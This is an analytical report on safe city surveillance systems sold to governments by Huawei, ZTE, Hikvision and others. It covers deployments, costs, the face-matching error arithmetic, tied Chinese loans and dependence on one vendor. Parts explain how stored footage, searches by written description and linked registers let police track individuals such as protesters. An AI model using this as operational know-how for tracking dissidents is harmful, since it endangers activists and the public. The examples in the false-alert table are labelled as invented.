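# Exported safe city surveillance systems and what they teach about controlling the spread of AI

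## What safe city systems are and where they have been sold

Safe city systems are packages of street cameras, recognition software and police control rooms that technology companies sell to governments, usually with a promise of less crime. Uganda bought one from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, for $126 million. Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019) reports that cameras were going up on street corners in Kampala, the capital, that August, with about 2,500 of a planned 3,200 in place, and that Huawei was to extend the system to all major towns. President Yoweri Museveni had announced a security plan in 2018 after a series of killings of political and government figures, and the purchase followed that plan, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda rights concerns over license plate tracking* (2023). A police statement quoted in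 The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* confirmed that officers were already using facial recognition, software that converts an image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces.

A safe city system includes cameras for streets and junctions, software that recognises faces and number plates, and a command centre where camera feeds, alerts and police databases come together. The vendor usually installs and maintains the system. It also trains the operators and provides continuing technical support, as Wairagala Wakabi, who directs an African digital policy organisation, explains in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using ‘smart City’ Systems to Monitor Dissent*. Huawei describes its Nairobi system as having 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems, and one command centre for more than 9,000 officers at 195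 police stations. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a research institute in Washington, reproduces that description in its survey of AI surveillance worldwide.

Vendors also sell safe city systems as "smart cities", which causes a lot of confusion because the term also covers projects that don't involve the police, such as traffic management or energy metering. Somkiat Tangkitvanich, a Thai technology expert, told Carnegie's researcher that a minister had boasted to him of a smart city in Phuket that turned out to be free internet for tourists.

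### The vendors

Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua are all Chinese companies, and a single project often combines their products. Huawei and ZTE are telecommunications companies that tend to build the command centre, while Hikvision and Dahua are best known for cameras. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives an example of a typical African deal, in which China Eximbank, a state bank, lends $250 million on condition that the government buys Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE.

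In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment found surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries, with Huawei alone in at least 50. The largest non-Chinese supplier was NEC of Japan, in 14 countries. American firms were in 32 countries, chiefly IBM (11), the data analysis company Palantir (nine) and the network equipment maker Cisco (six). Carnegie also lists Germany, France, Israel and South Korea among the democracies whose companies sell such equipment to repressive governments. The best-known Israeli company was AnyVision. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, a response from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, called it the largest facial recognition company outside China at the time.

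Later figures for Africa show a similar mix of suppliers. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in a 2026 survey (Nyabiage, *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*). South Korean and Russian companies each supplied three of the 11, and American and Israeli companies each supplied one (Ozibo, 2026, *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*).

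Governments often buy from several countries at once. According to Carnegie, Saudi Arabia used Huawei for its safe cities, NEC for facial recognition cameras and the British arms maker BAE for other mass surveillance systems. If one exporting country stops its own firms from selling, buyers therefore still have several other suppliers, although Chinese firms are typically the ones that offer a complete system with a loan.

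### How large the trade is

Nobody publishes sales figures for safe city systems, so researchers have built their own counts from public documents. Carnegie's 2019 index was one of the first. Steven Feldstein and volunteers compiled it from news reports, company documents, academic articles and campaign group publications, mostly from 2017 to 2019. He graded the sources by reliability and accepted the weakest only when others corroborated them. He found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries, and safe city platforms in 56.

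The index gives each country a yes or a no, so a government with one small project counts the same as one with thousands of cameras. It also does not distinguish lawful from unlawful use.

IPVM found that Feldstein's index both overcounted and undercounted AI surveillance. Some of his evidence concerned ordinary cameras without AI, including two case studies from 2009. He also missed that Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. Feldstein corrected several entries, but replied that he was looking for government use at scale, such as a thousand facial recognition cameras wired to an operations centre, rather than a few that a police department bought on its own. That is a sensible target and close to the definition of a safe city system. IPVM's complaint about the ranking of companies is harder to answer. Huawei and IBM had documented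 their city projects better than their rivals had, and an index built from public documents will favour firms that advertise, so Huawei's lead is probably real but smaller than it looks.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington institute, looked only at Huawei. Its paper *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”* lists 73 agreements in 52 countries, drawn from English and Chinese sources published up to September 2019. It counts an agreement only if it mentions a safe city or includes at least one of the public security products that Huawei sells under that label, such as a command centre or number plate recognition. This makes the list narrower than Huawei's own count, which reportedly covered smart city technology of all kinds in 90 countries in 2018, up from 40 a year earlier.

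However, CSIS counted 73 agreements, not working systems. Its count includes memoranda of understanding, which may never lead to a purchase, and one agreement could cover a whole country or a single private development. Its sources also included Carnegie's index and Huawei's promotional material, so the two surveys support each other less than their similar totals suggest.

*Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) reports that the Carnegie index had grown to 97 countries by 2022, 52 of them democracies. Some of the increase may come from counting more technologies. The 2022 list includes social media monitoring, which was not among the three categories in the 2019 paper.

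Spending on safe city systems is harder to count than the countries that have bought them. The most detailed attempt came in March 2026 from the African Digital Rights Network, a group of researchers and activists convened by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain. The network added up known spending on facial recognition and number plate tracking in 11 African countries and found a total of more than $2 billion. The table gives the country figures as Ozibo lists them, and the last column divides spending by the number of cameras.

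| Country | Known spending | Smart cameras | Spending per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $470 million | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | $456 million | 4,143 | $110,000 |
| Kenya | $219 million | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | $210 million | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | $189 million | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | $167 million | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | $147 million | 450 | $327,000 |
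| Egypt | $58 million | 6,000 | $10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | $10 million | no figure | |
| Algeria | no figure | 5,000 | |
| Rwanda | no figure | 849 | |

Senegal appears to have paid more than thirty times as much per camera as Egypt. Prices cannot differ that much for similar equipment, so either some of the sums include large extras, such as data networks and buildings, or some of the accounts are very incomplete, and quite possibly both. Uganda's figure is one and a half times the value of the 2019 Huawei contract, so it presumably includes other spending too.

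The rows add up to about $1.93 billion, slightly less than Ozibo's headline figure of "at least $2.1 billion". The institute says the true total is certainly higher, in a statement published in Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*. Governments often keep surveillance spending secret, two of the 11 countries surveyed had no figures, the other nine had incomplete public accounts, and the survey left out Africa's other 44 countries. Two of those, Ghana and Morocco, each spent over $250 million, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*. The same page also lists Zambia's spending as over $250 million, compared with $210 million in the 2026 table.

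Two other totals for Africa are not comparable. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, Gitahi and colleagues, 2023) puts spending at over $1 billion a year, but that includes phone and internet interception, social media monitoring and biometric identity systems. Tony Roberts, who also co-wrote the 2026 report, has since said that the African market could reach $10 billion, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication. That figure is an extrapolation from the 11 countries. The trade was still growing at the time, with Guinea signing a $56 million agreement in March 2026.

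Researchers disagree on which African countries to count. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* counts 16 governments using Huawei surveillance technology. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine countries with Chinese-backed systems and leaves out Nigeria, the biggest spender in the IDS survey. It is safest to treat every total as a minimum and to read very little into differences of a few countries between surveys.

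### Latin America, Asia and Europe

In Latin America, Ecuador financed its ECU-911 system with a $240 million Chinese loan in 2012, seven years before the cameras went up in Kampala. The system had more than 4,300 cameras and 16 response centres with 3,000 staff, according to Security Boulevard's *China is Fueling Surveillance Technology Adoption in Latin America* (2025). The loan was slightly larger than Kenya's total and paid for about twice as many cameras. The project began as an effort to modernise the emergency services, and Autonomia Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) ranks it among the most extensive surveillance systems in the region.

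Biometric Update's *Chinese biometric surveillance technology deployed internationally amid criticism* reports that Bolivia's government minister, Carlos Romero, told the press that a new surveillance system would make the country the safest on the continent. Provinces also buy these systems. The Star's *‘Safe like China’* (2019) describes ZTE installing cameras in Jujuy, in the far north of Argentina, in a deal small enough that few people outside the province had noticed it.

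Chatham House, a research institute in London, found that eight Latin American countries were using or had tried facial recognition in 2022, and four more planned to. This count isn't comparable with the African figures, because a government can buy facial recognition without the rest of a safe city system. Chinese firms also have more competitors in Latin America than in Africa. *Surveillance Tech In Latin America*, a report by the digital rights group Access Now, lists AnyVision, NEC and the French company IDEMIA alongside Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua.

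Asia is the largest market in CSIS's count, with 37 percent of Huawei's agreements, or about 27 of the 73. Sub-Saharan Africa has 22 percent, or about 16. Spending is less clear, partly because the supplier sometimes pays. In Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, the Chinese state company CEIEC provided the police command centre and its facial recognition system and paid at least part of the cost, according to Biometric Update's *Kyrgyzstan and Dominican tap Chinese biometric surveillance tech*.

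European cities have bought or accepted the same products. Marseille began a project with ZTE in 2016 that included an operations centre and nearly a thousand cameras. In 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a free demonstration system. In Belgrade, Huawei's plan for a thousand cameras with face and number plate recognition caused a national outcry. In Carnegie's index, 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies.

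### Dual use and AI proliferation

Police can use the same camera to find a stolen car or to identify people at a rally. Dual use here means that one product serves both a legitimate purpose and a harmful one, though in export law it usually means goods with civilian and military uses. Rights groups in Uganda warned of the harmful uses as soon as the cameras appeared, and Wakabi says the government has since used the system to identify protesters and opposition leaders.

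The Carnegie Endowment calls the technology "value neutral" and says the quality of a country's government determines how it is used. That seems broadly right, but it assumes that the systems reduce crime when used legitimately, and the evidence for this is thin. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the Kenyan regions its system covered. CSIS checked the national police figures and found a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. The IDS researchers found little evidence that crime had fallen in any of the 11 countries they studied, though Roberts adds that no government there had tried to measure this.

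AI proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to more holders, including some that other governments would prefer didn't have it. The word comes from nuclear weapons policy and can suggest that suppliers alone drive the spread. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) objects that research on the subject dwells on China's ambitions and neglects the local reasons for buying. Uganda's government, for example, was under pressure to respond to a string of unsolved killings.

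Safe city systems are a useful precedent because they have already spread despite the objections of a powerful state. In 2019 the United States was warning its allies against Chinese equipment, and even the small deal in Jujuy caused concern in Washington. The United States and others have also tried export licences and sanctions. More than a decade of purchases since Ecuador's loan provides a fuller record for testing those measures than AI chips and models yet do. The comparison is limited because cameras and command centres are bulky, take months to install and need a vendor's staff on site, whereas anyone with an internet connection can copy the files of a published AI model.

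## How the system works, from camera to police command centre

When a safe city system compares a face on the street with a stored one, it measures how similar they are. Someone has to choose how similar the two faces must be to count as a match, and that choice affects both how many wanted people the police find and how many people they stop by mistake.

### From a face to an alert

Face recognition follows much the same steps in every product. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes them for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of this software. A camera sends video to a server, where software looks for faces and lines each one up in a standard position. A neural network then converts each face into a list of numbers, called a vector or template. Developers train the network on many photographs so that two pictures of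 the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

The software compares the new vector with every vector on the watchlist, which stores the faces of people the police want to find. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold that the system's owner has set, an alert appears in the command centre.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that the scores aren't probabilities. An operator who sees a score of 0.9 can't conclude that the match is 90 percent certain. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, and others use one from 300 to 10,000. A new version of the software often needs a new threshold.

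Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust it for the person in the picture.

The operator compares the street image with the stored photograph and decides whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching or send officers. According to Grother, software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at a population they don't know well. People can still do better at ruling out a match, for example by noticing a small feature that appears in only one photograph. Operators will therefore catch some false alerts, but police can't count on them to catch all of them.

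Number plates are simpler to match than faces. The software finds the plate in the picture, reads the characters and looks them up in a list of wanted vehicles. Many cameras handle both faces and plates, including those that Nigeria has bought, according to ADF. Because plates are designed to be unique and legible, the lookup is exact and a long list causes far less trouble than it does with faces. A misread plate triggers a false alert only if the wrong text matches another vehicle on the list. However, a plate identifies the car but doesn't show who is driving it.

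### How many alerts are wrong

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly calls a match. The expected number of false alerts follows from it:

**false alerts = faces seen × watchlist size × false match rate**

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, it should expect five false alerts a day, which its staff can easily handle.

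A city's cameras capture far more faces. Suppose they capture 300,000 a day and the watchlist has 1,000 people on it. The same false match rate now gives 300 false alerts a day, or about one every five minutes. If 20 listed people pass the cameras and the system catches 90 percent of them, 18 of the 318 alerts are correct, or about 6 percent. The table shows how this share changes with the threshold and with the software's accuracy on local faces. All the figures, including those in the table, are invented.

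| Case | False match rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 90% of listed people caught | 1 in 1 million | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| Stricter threshold, 80% caught | 1 in 10 million | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Starting threshold, but ten times as many errors on local faces | 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% |

The share of correct alerts is low in the starting case because the software made 300 million comparisons to look for 20 people, even though it was wrong in only one comparison in a million. Police could still find such a system useful if operators check every alert carefully, but officers who treat an alert as an identification will mostly stop the wrong people.

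If the police searched a national ID database of 12 million people instead of the watchlist, the formula would give 3.6 million false matches a day, or an average of 12 for every face. The chance that a search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of people stored. With this database the chance is almost exactly 1, so almost every passer-by would set off an alert. To return to 300 false matches a day, the police would need a false match rate of one in 12 billion.

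The formula assumes that the software searches by making *N* separate comparisons. Grother notes that some algorithms work differently, and that their false alarms stay roughly constant as the database grows. The formula overestimates false alarms for those algorithms.

### What the test results show

The best algorithms come close to meeting that demand when the photographs are good. In 2023 IDEMIA's algorithm correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in NIST's test with 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by the competing developer Neurotechnology, reports what is probably the same result as a miss rate of 0.12 percent, with false alarms in 0.3 percent of searches. At that false alarm rate, 300,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would produce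 900 false alarms, rather than one or more for every face.

Accuracy has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it ranked first in the same 12-million test in August 2026, and that it made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs to border photographs. Weaker products also do well on clean images. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that an algorithm ranked only 112th in one of NIST's tests missed 1.08 percent of matching border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. By that standard, it is modest to assume that a system catches 90 percent of listed people.

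But people usually stand still in front of the camera for a mugshot or visa photograph. On a street they are walking, looking elsewhere and often far away. Grother describes a "capture envelope" of conditions in which face recognition should work, including head angle, lighting, blur and resolution. Modern algorithms can handle many conditions outside it. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Even a photograph with his head turned 90 degrees returned the portrait as the top match.

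Poor images cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that very small faces, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can get high similarity scores against the wrong people, and that false matches increase as the head turns away. A threshold chosen on clean photographs may therefore produce many more false alerts on street footage than the police expect. NIST's mugshot figures are best read as an upper limit on the accuracy a street camera can achieve.

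False positive rates also vary between groups. In 2019 NIST found that they often differed by factors of ten to more than a hundred, and were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people. This matters a great deal for systems sold in Africa, and is why the table includes the third case.

In more recent tests, the problem depends heavily on the product. NIST searched visa-style photographs against a database of about 350,000 people. In one example it highlights, false alarms were about 200 times as frequent for East Asian women as for European women. In another, they were about 19 times as frequent for West African women. With at least one algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

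These ratios partly reflect how many women from each region were in the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a bigger group offers more chances for a false match. If most false matches fall within a person's own group, adjusting for group size would reduce the first ratio to about 60 and raise the second to about 50. The published ratio therefore probably greatly understates the West African gap.

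Better cameras won't remove these differences. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches occur even with pristine photographs, mainly because faces are anatomically similar. The paper identifies too few examples of a group in the training data as one cause of the differences. Grother adds that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, so a good record in China is weak evidence of how a product will perform in Kampala or Lagos. Buyers can test it on local faces and raise the threshold, but a higher threshold will make them miss more of the people they are looking for.

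Misses have different causes, and better image capture can reduce them. NIST mentions underexposed images of dark-skinned people and cameras that don't adjust for very tall or short people.

### Searching stored footage

Live recognition triggers an alert only for people already on a watchlist. Most people at a protest aren't on one, so the system will miss them however accurate it is. Police can identify them later from stored footage, which makes recording more important than live alerts for identifying protesters.

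Officers can search in two ways. They can compare an unknown face from the footage with an ID database to find a name, or they can start with a known person's photograph and search the footage to find where that person has been.

For the first kind, police don't need a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, and a human reviewer chooses among them. NIST considers this method suitable for police investigations after an event. The method avoids the flood of alerts that a national database would cause on live video, and the reviewer has hours instead of seconds to compare faces.

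The software returns eight candidates even when the person isn't in the database, and then only the reviewer can prevent a wrongful arrest. Grother discusses two Americans, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition searches. The software is also more likely to miss the right person when the stored photograph is old. Searches with a 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. This could affect many young protesters in countries that issue ID cards to teenagers.

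The second kind of search produces few false matches. In the imaginary city, 30 days of footage contain 9 million faces. Comparing one activist's photograph with all of them, at a false match rate of one in a million, gives about nine false matches, which an officer could check in a few minutes. The correct matches would show where and when the cameras recorded her that month. The length of time the system keeps footage therefore matters as much as its accuracy in recognising faces.

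Newer models can also search video by written description, whereas older video search depended on categories that the developer had chosen in advance, such as the colour of a car. Developers train the newer models on images paired with captions, so that a picture and a sentence describing it produce similar vectors. An officer can then type "man in a yellow raincoat carrying a banner" and get scenes ranked by how closely they match. Some surveillance vendors now sell this kind of search.

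This lets officers find people who have covered their faces or turned away from the camera, and search for an activity or a slogan instead of a person. A description doesn't provide a name, and a common description will fit many people. But an officer can follow the man in the raincoat from camera to camera until one captures his face or number plate.

### What linked registers add

A camera network on its own recognises only the people and vehicles on its lists. Links to government registers let police find the names of people in its pictures. The ID register connects a face to a name and often an address, the vehicle register connects a number plate to an owner, and the SIM register connects a name to a phone number. With the phone number, police can ask the mobile operator for call records or the phone's location, where the law or practice allows it.

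Heidi Swart, an independent journalist in South Africa, told ADF that combining cameras with a population register lets the authorities track people in their daily lives. If the system also stores the data, she said, it can build an accurate map of a person's movements over time.

Links can also help correct mistakes. If the face match points to a man whose phone was in another city, an officer has a good reason to doubt it. But if the software matches the wrong face, the registers then supply a real name, address and phone number, which make the result look much more convincing than a similarity score alone.

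Linking cameras to databases mostly takes permissions and software, so it can happen years after the cameras go up, with no visible change in the street. The number of cameras is therefore a poor guide to how much linking has been done. A city with 500 cameras connected to a complete ID register may be able to identify more people than one with 5,000 unlinked cameras.

### What police actually have running

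Ecuador's ECU-911, which opened its first centre in February 2012, shows how far an installed system can fall short of the vendor's promises described above. Its operators were busy answering calls. *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023) reports about 62 million calls between 2012 and 2016, of which only 10 million were emergencies that needed a response.

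The Ecuadorian government denied at the time that the system used facial recognition, but Autonomia Digital says technical reports found the equipment in key cities ready for it to be added. Without that software, staff have to watch the screens or go through recordings themselves. TechNode, summarising an April 2019 New York Times investigation, reported that shortages of cameras and personnel had cast doubt on the system's effectiveness.

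Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane criticise the investigation for relying on a government that was feuding with the one that had bought the system. They interviewed several officials who had designed and run it, including an intelligence official who said her agency had access to the video but rarely used it. These officials have their own reasons to defend the project, but Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane still agree that the equipment was deteriorating from 2017 as budgets shrank, and from January 2019 also because a maintenance contract had lapsed.

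The most quoted figure for that decay may overstate it. Autonomia Digital says that more than 17 percent of the cameras became inoperative from 2022. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane trace a figure of 17 percent, or about 1,000 cameras, to a legislator's Twitter post in May 2021, which said the cameras were past their useful life. Old cameras may still work, so the number of broken ones could be well below 1,000. Autonomia Digital also says that the servers were close to their storage limits. Full servers seriously limit searches of stored footage, because the system must delete old video sooner or stop recording some new video.

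Software also becomes outdated, even when the cameras still work. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. A police force that bought its software in 2014 and never updated it still has the 2014 error rates, regardless of how newer algorithms perform in NIST's latest tests.

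An installed system can thus be much less capable than advertised, but it may improve later. Where the cameras still work and the hardware can support facial recognition, as Autonomia Digital says was the case in parts of Ecuador, a software update can add it without new cameras.

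## How the systems are sold and financed

Few police forces can pay for a safe city system out of their own budgets, so vendors often arrange a loan as well as supplying the cameras. The lender is typically a Chinese state bank that charges very little interest. Tajikistan borrowed $20.9 million for its system in 2013 at 1.5 to 2 percent over 20 years, according to AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary that tracks Chinese lending. AidData also reports that the Philippines signed a loan agreement for $275.9 million at 2 percent in 2021.

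Governments and vendors usually keep these contracts secret, but a court case in Pakistan, an audit in Mauritius and published loan agreements from Ecuador have revealed enough to describe three deals in some detail.

### From the vendor's offer to the contract

In 2009 Huawei approached Nadra, the authority that runs Pakistan's national ID database, and offered to build a surveillance system for Islamabad, the capital. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Nadra told the interior ministry that China might lend the money cheaply, and the ministry asked the government's foreign loans office to arrange a loan. That December, after the prime minister had waived the normal tender, the government gave Huawei a $124.7 million contract.

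A year later, the two governments signed a framework agreement, and China Eximbank lent Pakistan 850 million renminbi to pay Huawei. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 850 million government concessional loan for Safe City* gives the terms as 2 percent interest over 20 years, with a five-year grace period when Pakistan paid only interest. This was a tied loan, which the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country or a named company.

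Mauritius and Nigeria also chose their vendors before they signed their loans. Huawei sent Mauritius an unsolicited bid in 2015, the contracts followed in December 2017, and the loan came four months later. Nigeria signed a $470 million contract with ZTE in August 2010. That December it borrowed 85 percent of the price from China Eximbank and agreed to pay the rest itself, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit for Nigeria National Public Security*. Sometimes the vendor also helps design the project. Data Center Dynamics reported that Kenya's ICT ministry and Huawei together conceived a $172.7 million package for the new town of Konza, combining a safe city system with a national cloud data centre.

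The buyer and vendor agree on a price before the bank lends, often without a competing bid. In January 2011, a citizen went to Pakistan's Supreme Court over the price of Islamabad's system. He said that Karachi had built a similar system for $8 million and that another Chinese company had offered to do the Islamabad work for much less. The interior ministry replied that it had negotiated the price down from $151 million and that Islamabad's system was more advanced than Karachi's, according to The Express Tribune's *Too high a price* (2011).

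The court annulled the contract in August 2012, called the exercise "farcical" and told the government to start the procurement again under the normal rules. A month later China made the loan conditional on Huawei getting the work, according to unnamed sources in Dawn's *Chinese firm to provide equipment for safe city project*. The government asked the court to reconsider, arguing that judges couldn't strike down an agreement between two states, under which China had promised to subsidise the bank directly (The Express Tribune's *Safe City Project* (2012) summarises the petition).

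After a change of government, Pakistan exempted Huawei from tendering again and revived the deal. The new interior minister, Chaudhry Nisar Ali Khan, admitted that the equipment was available more cheaply but said there was no other option. Business Recorder reported that he later told parliament he had obtained a substantially larger system for the same money. The anti-corruption bureau found no evidence of wrongdoing. The court could cancel the contract, but it couldn't make China Eximbank lend for another supplier's equipment, so a fair tender was of little use to a government that needed the loan.

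### What a cheap loan is worth

Economists measure the generosity of a loan by its grant element:

**grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ sum lent)**

The present value of a future payment is its value today. It depends on a discount rate, which here should be the interest rate the government could have got from another lender.

Suppose a government that could otherwise borrow at 5 percent gets a 20-year loan of $100 million at 2 percent, with a five-year grace period. For the first five years it pays only interest, at $2 million a year. From year six it also repays $6.67 million of principal a year, and the interest falls as the debt shrinks. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar due in one year is worth 95 cents today and a dollar due in 20 years is worth 38 cents. All the payments together are worth about $72.5 million today. The loan's grant element is therefore about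 27.5 percent, as if the lender had given the government about $27.5 million.

The vendor can take back that gift by charging a higher price. If the government could buy the same system elsewhere for less than $72.5 million, it would do better to borrow at 5 percent and buy it there. The tied loan is the better deal only if the vendor's markup over the competitive price is less than about 38 percent.

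Islamabad's loan had these terms, and the court case produced figures for the test. *Non-transparent* (Khan 2012) reports that Pakistan's Planning Commission put the project's net value at $72 million, against a contract price of $124.7 million. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the repayments have a present value of about $90 million, so Pakistan overpaid by about $18 million. At 10 percent, their present value is about $58 million, so Pakistan came out ahead. The break-even rate is a little over 7 percent.

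However, the judgment also said that every department except the interior ministry had put the cost at at least three times the value of the equipment. If they were right, the equipment was worth at most $42 million, and Pakistan lost money even at 10 percent. That valuation may leave out installation and training, which a buyer would have to pay for anyway. I would still be surprised if a competitive tender had produced a price near $124.7 million.

 

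The table compares four loans. AidData's published grant elements are consistent with a discount rate of 10 percent, and the last column shows them recalculated at 5 percent, assuming yearly repayments.

| Borrower and year | Loan | Interest | Years (grace) | Grant element at 10% | Grant element at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2010 | RMB 850 million | 2% | 20 (5) | 53.1% | 27.5% |
| Nigeria, 2010 | $399.5 million | 2.5% | 20 (7) | 52.4% | 24.3% |
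| Ecuador, 2012 | $240 million | 7.159% | 8 (2) | 9.8% | −10.0% |
| Mauritius, 2018 | $73.7 million | 2% | 20 (7) | 56.0% | 29.2% |

Ecuador's loan for ECU-911 was much more expensive than the others. At 5 percent interest, its grant element is negative, which means that ordinary borrowing would have been cheaper. But Ecuador couldn't borrow from Western lenders at that rate, because they had shut it out after it defaulted in 2008. The loan's terms are partly an inference. AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911* says the money "likely" came from a larger loan that China Development Bank, another state bank, made in 2011, and applies that loan's terms.

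Oil sales secured the larger loan. Ecuador's state oil company had to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, which paid the proceeds into an account at the lending bank. The account always had to hold at least 130 percent of the repayment due that quarter, so the bank could draw on it if Ecuador missed a payment.

Autonomia Digital describes Chinese lending to Ecuador in this period as tied directly to Chinese suppliers, but the loan documents are less clear. AidData reports that Ecuador could spend this part of the money as it chose, though it also says that Ecuador's oil-backed loans required investment in specific projects. In December 2011, Ecuador signed with the Chinese state company CEIEC for the second phase of ECU-911, but no formal tie between the lending and CEIEC has been established.

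### When the loan is only part of the bill

In Mauritius the police will pay far more for their safe city system than China lent for it. China Eximbank lent $73.7 million to Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, which used the money towards Huawei's contract and leased the system to the police for 20 years. For the cameras and command centre, the police owe $13 million in advance, $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the next 13, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*. With radios and steel camera poles, the total is $465.3 million before tax. Discounted at 5 percent, that total is worth about $290 million, nearly four times the loan.

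Maintenance and data hosting over 20 years may explain much of the difference, but the national auditors couldn't check. The police said non-disclosure clauses prevented them from handing over the contracts, and the auditors saw only extracts. The audit office questioned whether those clauses were constitutional, since the constitution gives it access to all public accounts. Kasenally writes in *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* that the project is "replete with red flags" in a country reputed to be one of Africa's best democracies.

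These contracts also help explain the strange prices per camera in the IDS survey. Excluding the poles, the two Mauritian leases total $456 million, exactly the survey's figure for the country, so the price of $110,000 per camera in Mauritius probably includes two decades of service. The survey's $470 million for Nigeria matches the 2010 ZTE contract, which covered about 2,000 cameras but also a national communications network with 1.5 million subscriber lines, video conferencing and police databases.

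### Delivery, repayment and upgrades

A grace period gives the borrower time to get a system working before it repays any principal. In Pakistan, the court case used up that time, and the first repayment fell due in December 2015, three months before Islamabad's command centre began operating. China Eximbank later let Pakistan suspend payments for three successive six-month periods, from July 2020 to the end of 2021.

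Mauritius had delays as well. In January 2021, 19 months after the planned completion date, Huawei's smart cameras were working at only 756 of 2,000 sites, and one of seven local command centres was ready.

Nigeria has to repay its loan even though the system it bought stood idle for years because it cost too much to run. Vandals and road accidents destroyed most of the camera equipment. By the end of 2020 Nigeria had paid $89 million in interest and $92 million in principal and still owed $307 million, due by 2030. President Muhammadu Buhari said in June 2020 that his government had revived the system, but Nigerian Tribune's *Chinese loans* found it abandoned.

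Systems that keep working need new equipment, and the original purchase often leads to others. Islamabad's police said in 2022 that their cameras and control room software were already outdated. The government is now spending 7.5 billion rupees on an expansion and had spent 4.8 billion of it by the end of June 2026, according to APP's *Safe City Islamabad expansion gets Rs2,699.339 million in PSDP 2026-27* (2026). Cameroon began with 70 Huawei cameras in 2014, has expanded in several phases with borrowed money, and reportedly hopes to reach 24,000, according to China Global South Project. Such purchases can also become part of wider relations between governments. Eng (2026) notes in *From Corridors to Code* that China and Pakistan included safe city systems in the 2017–2030 plan for their economic corridor.

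### Dependence on one supplier

Ecuador repaid the 2011 loan in September 2018, nine months early, but it still depended on its supplier. ECU-911 ran on closed protocols, so Ecuador couldn't easily update the software or connect another company's devices. Many of the manuals were in Chinese. Officials told the National Assembly that several of the technicians who understood the system had resigned, and that CEIEC then hired them at higher salaries. *The Weight of China in Ecuador*, published by Diálogo Américas, a US military magazine with an obvious interest in the subject, reports their testimony.

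At the same hearing, Juan Zapata, then the head of ECU-911, said that at least 1,100 of 6,500 cameras, or 17 percent, were out of service by 2022. His statement is a better source for the number of broken cameras than the legislator's Twitter post.

By then US sanctions on CEIEC had made it impossible for Ecuador, which uses the dollar, to keep paying the company. ECU-911 asked CEIEC to suggest a replacement. Maintenance had cost $500,000 for a year. The new offer, at six times the monthly price, was $1.5 million for six months of limited technical support, with no maintenance and a waiver of liability if the system failed. Ecuador didn't renew the contract and began looking for Western suppliers.

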